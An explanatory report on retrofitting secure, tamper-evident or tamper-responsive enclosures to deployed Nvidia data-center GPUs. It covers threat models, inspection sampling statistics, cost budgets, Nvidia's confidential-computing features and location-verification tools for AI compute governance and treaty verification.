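# Secure enclosures that can be retrofitted to Nvidia GPUs with little loss of performance

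## What a secure GPU enclosure is and why anyone would retrofit one

A secure GPU enclosure is a physical barrier around the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models, made so that nobody can alter or probe the GPUs unnoticed. Most designs put sensors in or behind the barrier. Retrofitting one means adding it to GPUs that Nvidia has already built, or that a data center already runs, without changing the chip.

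Technicians who replace failed parts, employees of the cloud company, and especially the operator (the party that owns or runs the machines and decides who comes in) can get to a GPU in a data center, and some of them could benefit from opening the server. While a model runs, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) sit in the GPU's memory, where a thief could copy them and so obtain the model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that one compromised device can be enough for this. The GPU also holds a secret key with which it signs attestations, statements of which device is running and in what configuration. An operator with a copy of that key could pass off a modified machine as an untouched one. The operator could also try to disable controls that enforce a regulator's or treaty's limits on how the GPUs may be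 used. Disabling them on a single GPU gains very little, since training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs, so the operator may have to repeat the work on thousands or even millions of devices.

Guards, badges and cameras protect against some of this, but the operator controls them. They are of little use to a verifier, the party that wants assurance about the GPUs, if the operator is under suspicion. Nvidia's own confidential computing, which encrypts a workload to protect it from the machine's operator, does not solve this problem either. Petrie and Aarne write that, as of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

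### The hardware

The computing happens on the die, a piece of silicon. In Nvidia's H100, the GPU behind much of the AI build-out of 2023 and 2024, the die measures a little under three centimetres on a side and gives off up to 700 watts of heat. The newer B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die hold the weights and intermediate results. The die and memory sit on a circuit board with power converters and connectors. The whole assembly is called an accelerator, a general term for hardware built for AI computation.

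Operators rarely run one GPU alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists two of the most common arrangements. The DGX H100 is a server with eight GPUs, ordinary processors (CPUs) and fans that blow air across the heat sinks. The NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. Each of its trays holds four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switches connect all 72 GPUs to one another. The chips are cooled by liquid running through cold plates, which are metal plates pressed against them.

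Data leaves the accelerator mainly over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, and PCIe, the standard link from a GPU to the rest of its server. A network interface controller (NIC) then connects the server to the cluster. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3,000 gigabytes per second between die and memory, 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. The further an enclosure's wall is from the die, therefore, the less data per GPU crosses it. Some data always crosses the wall, as do power and heat, so every enclosure needs feedthroughs, the points where a cable, pipe or airflow passes through.

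### Resistance, evidence and response

Engineers distinguish three kinds of protection against tampering. A safe is tamper-resistant because it is hard to open, although someone with enough time and the right tools will succeed. A jam jar lid with a button that pops up when the vacuum is lost is tamper-evident, because it shows that the jar has been opened but doesn't prevent anyone from opening it. Some cash boxes in security vans are tamper-responsive, because they spray ink over the banknotes when a robber forces them open.

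According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), tamper responses for computing hardware range from deleting the sensitive information on the chip (zeroization) to permanent self-destruction. These responses need sensors that keep working when the power is off, which usually means a battery, and a false alarm may ruin a working GPU. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the hardware.

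The kind of enclosure a GPU needs depends on what its operator is trying to prove. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for claims about past use, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because a broken seal would not deter an operator who has decided to break the promise openly. The enclosure would have to disable the GPU before the operator could remove the controls.

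### The flexHEG proposal

The idea of putting GPUs in such enclosures comes largely from a diplomatic problem. Two states might each be willing to limit some kind of AI development if the other did too, but neither wants foreign inspectors reading its code, and there is no third party they both trust. In August 2024, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposed using the hardware itself to check compliance. It described four layers: a secure processor that decides whether a computation complies with agreed rules, connections that supply it with information, a mechanism that detects intrusion and disables the chip, and a power source that keeps working if the cable is cut. The memo required that there be no feasible way to bypass the check and keep the device usable, even with very sophisticated tampering. It expected compelling prototypes by the end of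 2025.

Later the same month, the interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a design in which one tamper-responsive enclosure holds each GPU, its memory and a secure processor that sits between the GPU and the outside world. Manufacturers had used similar enclosures for over twenty years around cryptographic coprocessors, small devices that guard secret keys. GPUs give off much more heat than these devices, may have more extensive or more delicate connections, and run hot enough to upset the calibration of the enclosure's sensors. A footnote raised the possibility of a quicker but weaker version, an early form of the retrofit, in which an extra assembly step would make existing H100s tamper-evident and new firmware would supply the rules.

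*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, from the same year, identified much the same difficulty. Cooling and high-bandwidth connections must both link the inside and outside of the enclosure, and the paper called doing this affordably and at scale "an outstanding challenge". It also noted that there was little evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the full proposal, which came out in three parts in April 2025. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), credits the original concept to David "davidad" Dalrymple, one of its four authors. The second covers the engineering and the third covers international agreements. By then the design had two main components. The guarantee processor is a small auditable chip that monitors the accelerator and signs claims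 about what it does, for instance that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train, without revealing anything else. The secure enclosure stops the operator from feeding the guarantee processor false readings or cutting it off. The two would work separately, so that different parties could design and make them.

The guarantee processor is only as trustworthy as the enclosure around it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that hardware governance mechanisms in general work only if their components are secure against attack, and that how to protect those components from tampering is still a research question.

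The proposal's security claims became more modest between 2024 and 2025. The interim report said it was unclear whether a nation state could break the best enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne thought that nation states probably could, and that the open question was the cost per device. They also accepted tamper-evident enclosures as good enough for some uses and gave retrofitting its own section. These changes are related, because a design that doesn't have to destroy the chip is easier to add to hardware that someone else designed.

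### The case for retrofitting

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that building the protection into the accelerator would be more secure. Signals that never leave the die are hard to alter, and if the GPU and its guarantee processor are part of the same piece of silicon, nobody can divert the GPU before the processor is installed. They object to the time this would take. They roughly estimate that a change would need one to four years to reach all leading accelerator designs. Citing Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years between the launch of a new generation and the point where the old one is no longer useful for frontier development. The changeover would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. If Nvidia started at the end of 2026, the changeover would be complete between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034.

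The one-to-four-year figure is less certain. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, so Petrie and Aarne rely only on reports that a major architectural change takes about three years. The timing also depends heavily on when the change is ready, because a design that just misses one generation could wait two years or more for the next. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, launched in late 2022, and Blackwell reached volume in early to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, has already started to ship.

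The data on the fade-out are firmer. Suppose the installed stock of computing power multiplies by *g* each year, and every chip sold after a launch belongs to the new generation. After *t* years, the old generation's share is then 1/*g*^*t*. Epoch AI put this growth at 2.3 times a year for Nvidia chips since 2019. At that rate, the old chips fall to 10 percent of the stock after about 2.8 years and to 4 percent after about 3.9, which is close to the range that Petrie and Aarne use. Nvidia's Volta and Ampere generations both declined at about this rate. Ampere entered Epoch AI's table in the spring of 2020, and its predecessor, Volta, was down to 11 percent by early 2023 and 4 percent a year later. Ampere fell from 86 percent to 21 percent within seven quarters of the arrival of its successor, Hopper.

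Newer figures shorten the estimate slightly. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the same formula gives a fade-out of 2.4 to 3.4 years and a total of 3.4 to 7.4 years. Sales have shifted to newer chips just as fast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. The newer growth figure calls for some caution because it covers all manufacturers and relies on Epoch AI's estimates of sales that companies do not consistently disclose. The bigger uncertainty is whether the growth will last. Petrie and Aarne doubt that it can continue at this pace long past 2030, when the chips would need a significant fraction of all electricity. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the old generation would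 take almost six years to shrink to a tenth of total capacity.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Old chips fall to 10% | Old chips fall to 4% | Total with 1–4 years of redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (Nvidia, since 2019) | 2.8 years | 3.9 years | 3.8–7.9 years |
| 2.6-fold (all makers, latest year) | 2.4 years | 3.4 years | 3.4–7.4 years |
| 1.5-fold (hypothetical slowdown) | 5.7 years | 7.9 years | 6.7–11.9 years |

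Even a small share of the stock can be a lot of chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Four percent of that is 800,000, or fifty times the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects data-center chips already in circulation to keep running for a substantial period outside any hardware governance regime. A country that export controls bar from the newest Nvidia chips will rely on its old ones for longer than the global average, and it may be the treaty partner whose chips the others want to check. So 7.9 years is not an upper limit for a verifier who cares about all the capable hardware in the world.

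Because of the same growth, a retrofit that fits only the GPUs installed now would cover a shrinking share of the stock. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's GPUs will be 38 percent of it in one year and about 2 percent in four. A useful retrofit would have to fit the GPUs that Nvidia sells before the redesigned chip appears, since those will be most of the unprotected stock by then. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment because AI development after 2030 may still run on the data centers that companies build between 2025 and 2030.

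Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years, and a complete retrofitted system in two to four if integration goes smoothly. The estimate for the integrated design is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a retrofit would save roughly two to four years. But a retrofit is harder to secure. GPUs leave the factory without the added parts, so somebody has to guard them until installation, and an attacker can more easily separate an added guarantee processor from the accelerator than one built into the same chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the enclosure to defend against this separation, so a retrofit depends more on its enclosure than an integrated chip would.

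## Setting the requirements: the adversary, the assurance and the allowed cost

Whether an enclosure is secure enough depends on who the adversary is and what they want. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker needs a week and $50,000 to open an enclosure, alter the GPU inside and close everything up again without a trace. A thief who wants the weights of a leading model has to do this only once, and $50,000 is very little compared with what the model cost to train, so the enclosure is almost worthless against the thief. An operator who wants to train a forbidden model may need 10,000 altered GPUs. That would take $500 million and nearly 200 years of labour, which the operator would have to spread over a large staff and still keep secret, so the same enclosure may be good enough against the operator.

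### Who has access, and what counts as failure

A company that runs its model on rented GPUs mainly wants to keep the weights secret, and the enclosure fails if even one copy gets out. The adversaries are the cloud company's staff and anyone who can bribe, impersonate or slip past them. These adversaries have the GPUs within reach for years, although an intruder may get only a few minutes alone with a server on a single visit.

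*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers thieves whose operations are comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. It calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory, where data sits unencrypted, and for a guarded room around the hardware. Two cleared people must be present at all times and escort everyone else. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is outside a locked container. In such a room, an enclosure that delays an intruder for ten minutes is already useful. A cloud customer gets this benefit only if it trusts the cloud company's guards.

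For a domestic regulator, the adversary is the AI developer. A developer with its own data center has sole access to the GPUs for their whole working life and employs the guards. But it is subject to the law, and Petrie and Aarne expect that it would tell only a few trusted employees about any tampering, because any of them might report it. They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which is only partly reassuring, because dozens of employees kept quiet and it took outside testing to expose them. One altered GPU hardly matters to the regulator, but the enclosure fails if the developer can alter enough GPUs to train or run a model outside the rules.

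Rival states under a treaty are the hardest case. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that a government and all its companies are cheating together. They have the GPUs for as long as they like and can practise on copies of the enclosure until an attack works. Petrie and Aarne think hundreds of specialists could work on such an attack in secret, or thousands if the effort were open. The state may also have helped to design or build the enclosure and deliberately left a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each from a different bloc. They doubt that commercial products would be secure enough, because chip companies are in a hurry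 and their customers can't easily judge security.

What counts as failure under a treaty depends on the scale of cheating that matters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set the scale at thousands of AI chips running for several months. Cankaya leaves open how much secret computing would be consequential. The verifier might also use the added hardware to steal the operator's models or data. An enclosure for treaty use therefore has to satisfy both sides, and the operator will want to inspect it too.

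### Covert and overt adversaries

Cryptographers used to work mainly with two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees. A malicious adversary may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added one in between, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind businesses, politicians and diplomats, for whom exposure is damaging.

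Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a way of cheating would succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε·*p*. With ε at 0.5, a method that would succeed 80 percent of the time must be detected at least 40 percent of the time. Aumann and Lindell state explicitly that this does not prevent cheating. They were writing about parties who compute something together by exchanging messages, so applying the idea to enclosures is an analogy. Cankaya applies it by comparing the expected gain with the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught. A state that values the gain at half the penalty is deterred only if the chance of detection is above 50 percent.

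Aumann and Lindell also give a stricter version, in which a cheater who is caught learns nothing. They compare cheating without this condition to robbing a bank when even the robbers who are caught may keep the money. Stolen weights pose the same problem, because the thief still has the copy even if an inspector finds the broken seal quickly.

Tamper evidence works better for claims about past use, because the verifier can wait for the inspection before believing the claim. Suppose an operator declares every three months that its GPUs ran only permitted workloads. If inspectors find altered enclosures, the verifier rejects the declaration and knows that somebody cheated, which a covert adversary wants to avoid. The delay does little harm if nobody can gain much by cheating between inspections.

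An overt adversary, such as a state that has decided to break a treaty openly, will already be using the GPUs as it likes by the time inspectors find the broken seals. Only an enclosure that disables the chip when it detects tampering can therefore enforce a promise about future use against such an adversary.

A state that has hidden its violations for years can begin violating the treaty openly once it has enough to gain. The frequency of inspections therefore matters as much as their thoroughness. Petrie and Aarne write that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs in 56 days. If inspectors came only twice a year, a state could break the seals, finish a training run of that length and leave the treaty with the trained model before the next visit.

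Petrie and Aarne would accept an imperfect enclosure if most actors would lose more than they gained by getting around it. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. They say impromptu inspections under it made secret violations less worthwhile. Nuclear safeguards are a better precedent, because the convention has no inspection regime and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

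### What random inspections can catch

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks declared nuclear material by sampling. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, give its measure of performance: the probability of finding at least one defective item when enough items are defective to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. A verifier of GPUs can reason in the same way. Let *f* be the share of enclosures that the operator has altered, *d* the chance that an inspector who examines an altered one notices, and *n* the number that inspectors pick at random. Each inspection exposes the cheating with probability *f*·*d*. All *n* inspections miss it with probability (1 − *f*·*d*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one altered unit is

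*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*·*d*)^*n*

Suppose an operator has altered 1 percent of its enclosures and a verifier inspects 300. If inspectors never overlook an alteration, they have a 95 percent chance of catching the operator. If they overlook half of the alterations, the chance drops to 78 percent, and they need about 600 inspections to bring it back to 95 percent. As long as the altered share stays the same, 300 inspections work about as well for a million enclosures as for 30,000.

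If the cheater needs a fixed number of GPUs, however, the share falls as the fleet grows. Suppose the cheater needs 2,048, as in DeepSeek's run, and each GPU has its own enclosure. That is about 2 percent of a fleet of 100,000, and 145 flawless inspections give a 95 percent chance of detection. In a fleet of a million it is 0.2 percent, and the verifier needs about 1,460 inspections for the same chance. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, found the same pattern for a scheme in which inspectors look for stored traces of training as well as tampered chips. Inspectors must check a roughly fixed fraction of the stockpile, and that fraction shrinks as the forbidden run gets larger. Shavit judged that an organisation about the size of the IAEA could monitor training runs of 10^25 operations or more.

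Now suppose the operator has altered only one of 10,000 units. Inspecting 300 at random has a 3 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors would have to examine 9,500 for a 95 percent chance, and if they miss half of all alterations, even examining every unit once gives only a 50 percent chance. Random inspection can deter an operator who has to cheat on a large scale, but it cannot protect a secret stored in every GPU. A cloud customer therefore needs an enclosure or guards that respond to an intrusion as it happens.

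The operator can also try to keep altered units out of the sample. Petrie and Aarne mention that a company could report a few of them as lost. If the verifier accepts a loss of 1 percent, the operator can alter 1 percent of its GPUs and report them as lost, and no sample will contain one. Missing units therefore have to count against the operator, at least above some small agreed number.

A more serious weakness is that the formula treats each inspection as an independent chance to notice an alteration. Cankaya points out that a state could test its attacks in secret and use only those that have proved reliable. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the state has found a method inspectors can never detect, and that otherwise they detect every alteration they inspect. They would still notice half of all alterations on average, but 300 inspections would catch the operator only 48 percent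 of the time instead of 78 percent, and further inspections could not raise this above 50 percent.

Other kinds of evidence would help more than a bigger sample. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including chip features, network monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, so that a cheater who gets past one must still get past the others. They list tamper-proof server enclosures among the engineering problems that still need work. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee tamper detection against a highly capable state, and therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will also watch the hardware.

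Sampling can also cast suspicion on an honest operator. If one intact enclosure in 100 looks tampered with, 300 inspections have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false finding, the same chance that perfect inspectors would have of catching an operator who had altered 1 percent. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5 percent, inspectors could misjudge no more than about one intact enclosure in 5,800. Otherwise they need a reliable second test. Without one, according to Cankaya, cheaters have less to fear if the parties dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, and the agreement soon collapses if they treat every fault as a violation. In the draft, Cankaya proposes learning the typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on investigative steps that end in a finding of either error or malice.

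### An acceptance table and a budget

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for the whole flexHEG system. Many, such as accurate timekeeping and secure updates, concern the guarantee processor. The table below lists the main goals that an enclosure can meet or fail to meet. Petrie and Aarne give a number only for cost and otherwise write of "minimal" effects and "infrequent" false positives, so the last column lists what a tester could measure.

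| Property | Goal, after Petrie and Aarne | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Evidence of tampering against covert adversaries; a response that disables the accelerator against overt ones | Time and cost per altered unit for each class of attack; share of altered units that inspectors notice |
| Heat | Works with air and liquid cooling, without much added thermal resistance | Chip temperature and speed at full power, with and without the enclosure |
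| Link speed | No significant effect on latency or throughput in relevant workloads | Speed of real training and inference jobs across many GPUs, with and without the enclosure |
| Reliability | No substantial loss, through either regular maintenance or tolerance of partial failures | Added failures per 1,000 GPUs per year; time to repair |
| False alarms | Rare enough to avoid disruption | False alarms per enclosure per year; false findings per inspection |
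| Cost | Roughly 1–2%, 5% or 20% extra, depending on the circumstances | Purchase, installation, inspection, electricity and lost computing time |

The pass mark in each row depends on the adversary. A regulator who relies on inspections can do without a response that disables the chip, in which case a false alarm leads to an inspection rather than the loss of a GPU. A cloud customer may not care how many units an attacker can alter in a year, because even one would be unacceptable.

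Existing failure rates suggest how reliable the enclosures must be. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, stopped 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. According to figures that Petrie and Aarne cite, hardware caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops. Operators are used to faults, but they would notice new ones. If each of 16,000 enclosures raised a false alarm once in 100 years on average, the cluster would have one every two to three days. If each false alarm destroyed a GPU, the operator would lose 1 percent of its GPUs each year.

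That loss alone could use up the extra cost developers would normally accept. In what they call a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put that at 1–2 percent in typical conditions, 5 percent if regulation requires it, and 20 percent if there is high-level support. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping the cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. Aarne and Petrie write that going from 5 to 10 percent, to pay for duplicate parts from rival blocs, would not make the approach unworkable. All of these figures are judgements rather than measurements.

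Only part of this money would be available for the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne's allowance also has to pay for the guarantee processor, and Cankaya's covers a complete verification system. For an accelerator that costs, say, $30,000, 1–2 percent of the price is $300 to $600 for all the added hardware. Lost speed counts against the same budget, because an operator whose GPUs run 5 percent slower has to buy about 5.3 percent more of them to do the same work. A 2 percent slowdown would therefore use up the typical allowance before the enclosure was paid for.

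## What security deployed Nvidia GPUs already have

An enclosure can use security features that the GPU already has. Since the Hopper generation, Nvidia's data-center GPUs have been able to reject altered firmware, identify themselves with a secret key and encrypt the data they exchange with the rest of the server. Operators have already paid for these features, so using them takes nothing from the small budget for added hardware. But Nvidia designed them for customers who rent GPUs from companies they don't trust, and a verifier's needs are different.

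### How a GPU starts up in confidential mode

The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a section of the server that the CPU isolates and encrypts so that even the server's administrators can't read it. The GPU has to join this protected area before the customer sends it anything secret. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU joins.

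The root of trust is a part of the die that nobody can change after manufacture, and every later check relies on it. It first verifies the GPU's identity using a key that Nvidia fused into the chip. Secure boot then loads the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, only if Nvidia has signed it. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset.

Secure boot makes a retrofit safer but also dependent on Nvidia. An operator can't load firmware that misreports what the GPU is doing unless it finds a flaw in the signature check or obtains Nvidia's signing key. A regulator can't load its own firmware either, so the new firmware in the flexHEG interim report's quick H100 retrofit would need Nvidia's signature.

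Next, the driver, which controls the GPU from the CPU, opens a session with the GPU's firmware. They establish a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets both calculate the same secret from the messages they swap, while an eavesdropper can't. Because the exchange alone doesn't show the customer whether the GPU is genuine, the GPU also supplies an attestation report, which covers its firmware too. Ordinary GPU programs can't start until the report passes a check.

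Nvidia runs a remote service that can do this checking, using manifests of what an untampered GPU should report. This is convenient for cloud customers, but a treaty partner might object because Nvidia would then make the chip, sign its firmware and judge its report.

From then on, the CPU and GPU encrypt what they send each other with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, using a 256-bit key. Each message gets a different 96-bit number, so two identical messages look different once encrypted. Both ends keep count of these numbers, so if someone records a message and sends it again later, the receiver will use a different number and decryption will fail. A tag calculated with the key also lets the receiver detect whether anyone has changed the message on the way.

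Because the GPU can't access the virtual machine's memory directly, the sender puts encrypted data in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that anyone in control of the server can read. The receiver then copies the data out and decrypts it. This extra copying takes time. Blackwell GPUs can avoid it by encrypting data directly on the PCIe link if the CPU can do the same, although Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this partly as a future option in August 2025.

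Confidential mode also restricts several other ways to access the GPU. Servers contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, through which technicians inspect and update the machine remotely. In confidential mode, this controller gets only anonymous health data from the GPU. The GPU also disables its debugging port and the performance counters that developers use to see how their programs run. Losing the counters could make it harder for a guarantee processor to tell what kind of workload is running.

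A verifier can't use any of these features to learn what the GPU has computed. An attestation report covers firmware and settings, so it looks the same whether the GPU is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Someone also has to switch on confidential mode. A cloud customer can insist on this by withholding its weights until it has a valid report, but nobody can do the same when a developer trains on its own GPUs. If the developer does use confidential mode, the encryption also hides the training from the verifier. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor checks the workload, and current GPUs have nothing that does this.

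### What each generation supports

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with Hopper, so a retrofit for the A100 and other Ampere GPUs can't use it. The added hardware would have to provide the encryption itself, and the enclosure would have to cover the connection between that hardware and the GPU.

Hopper's original mode assigns one GPU to one virtual machine, which is too little for the largest models. Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs in an H100 or H200 server, and the four switches that connect them, to a single virtual machine. According to Nvidia, attestation then covers the switches as well as the GPUs. To gain speed, Nvidia removed the encryption from NVLink in this mode. Only traffic between the GPUs and the CPU is still encrypted, so the GPUs exchange intermediate results, and sometimes parts of the model, unencrypted.

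Protected PCIe mode also needs recent firmware, a recent driver and an AMD or Intel CPU that can run confidential virtual machines. Operators can easily update the firmware and driver, but they have to replace CPUs that are too old.

Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt NVLink traffic. But in the mode that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, a virtual machine can have at most eight GPUs. A Blackwell NVL72 rack connects 72, so a model spread over the whole rack would not fit in one protected virtual machine.

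Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to the rack, joining 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them in a single security domain. Nvidia says it runs at up to 98 percent of its unprotected speed. VentureBeat called it the first platform with rack-scale confidential computing and wrote that it encrypts every bus, but neither VentureBeat nor Nvidia specifies whether that includes the connection between each GPU die and its HBM, which holds the weights. Nvidia also offers "confidential bare metal", in which an AI company runs its model directly on dedicated machines and verifies them itself, without trusting the company that hosts them.

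The more links the GPUs encrypt, the less an enclosure has to cover. An enclosure for a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode would have to include the switches and all the NVLink connections, since anyone who tapped them could read the data. A Rubin rack encrypts the data on those connections, so the enclosure could in principle be much closer to each GPU.

### The physical attacks that Nvidia excludes

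Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential computing is meant to withstand threats including software attacks, attempts to restore old software versions, attacks on the encryption and "basic physical attacks". Their example of a basic physical attack is inserting a device into a connection, such as PCIe or the CPU's memory bus, to read the data that passes through.

Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what it claims to stop but doesn't define them. Opening the chip package presumably counts as sophisticated. Many attacks are easier than that but harder than attaching a device to a connector, and a verifier can't tell from the document which of them Nvidia claims to stop. A rival state could probably carry out the sophisticated ones.

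They also exclude denial of service. Encryption cannot stop an operator from cutting a GPU's power or network connection. A cloud customer then loses computing time but no secrets, because the GPU destroys its session keys when it resets. This is a bigger problem for a verifier, who cannot tell whether a GPU that has stopped reporting is broken, unplugged or running a forbidden workload.

In 2025, university researchers showed that physical attacks can undermine confidential computing on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. Nvidia draws no clear line between basic and sophisticated attacks, so it is hard to judge whether these attacks break its security promise or fall outside it. The answer makes little difference for an enclosure, since the operator has physical possession of the hardware.

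On Hopper and Blackwell, security depends on the CPU as well as the GPU, because the GPU shares its data with a virtual machine that an AMD or Intel CPU protects. An operator who gets past that protection may be able to read a customer's weights in the virtual machine without touching the GPU. An enclosure around the GPU alone would not prevent this.

### Checking location in software

The fastest retrofit is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-center GPUs that the company introduced in 2025. It needs no new hardware, and an operator can install it on GPUs that are already running. A small program on each server sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service, where the owner can check their location, their health and whether their configuration is intact. Fleet Intelligence is free and available as an open-source project, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence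 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

Nvidia's tracking software estimates a GPU's position from the data it reports and from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Delay is useful because it sets a limit that the operator can't argue with. Suppose a trusted server sends a message to a GPU and receives the reply after a time *t*. No signal travels faster than light, whose speed *c* is about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the message had to go there and back. The distance *d* therefore satisfies

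*d* ≤ *c*·*t*/2

If a GPU answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Slow equipment and indirect cables enlarge the circle in which the GPU could be, but no operator can make a distant GPU answer sooner than light allows. If servers in several places measure the delay, the GPU must be where all their circles overlap.

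Timing shows only that some device nearby answered. A signature made with the GPU's own key identifies the GPU that answered, as long as nobody has copied the key. An operator with a copy could have another machine answer from the permitted place while the GPU worked elsewhere. Location checking therefore depends on the same physical security as attestation.

Nvidia's location verification is also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a GPU is in Malaysia or China, which is what export controls need. The method can't distinguish a declared data center from a secret one a few miles away, as a treaty verifier would want, or show who is using the GPU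 over the internet.

Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but Nvidia offers attestation through it only on the last two. The evidence is weaker for Hopper GPUs such as the H100, because the verifier has to rely on reports from software on a machine that the operator controls. Hopper GPUs can already produce attestation reports for confidential computing, so the limitation is not in the hardware.

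Nvidia first required Fleet Intelligence only for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. These companies will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency in charge of export controls. Nvidia had not given a start date or listed the chips covered, according to Voltgrid News, or disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

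Nvidia says more than 100,000 data-center GPUs are currently covered, but no outsider has checked this figure. Even if each were worth two H100s, they would be only 1 percent of Epoch AI's end-of-2025 estimate of 20 million H100 equivalents. That estimate includes other companies' chips, so the covered share of Nvidia's GPUs would be somewhat higher, but most of them are clearly not covered.

Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the hardware is still there. Inspectors who only count machines can be fooled. According to Tom's Hardware, US prosecutors accuse people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme involved false paperwork and dummy server shells, with the real servers moving on after the inspections. Inspectors would be much harder to fool if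 they required a signed attestation report from every machine, because an empty shell can't produce one.

Regular reports would also help between inspections. If a state took GPUs off the network for a secret training run as long as DeepSeek's, the verifier would notice the missing reports well before the run ended. It would still have to find out whether the cause was a violation or a network fault, but it could send inspectors at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled visit.

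### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon mandate something similar. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, as Eastland explained in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Three days before a Senate hearing on Nvidia's export compliance, the company announced that it would make tracking mandatory for some customers.

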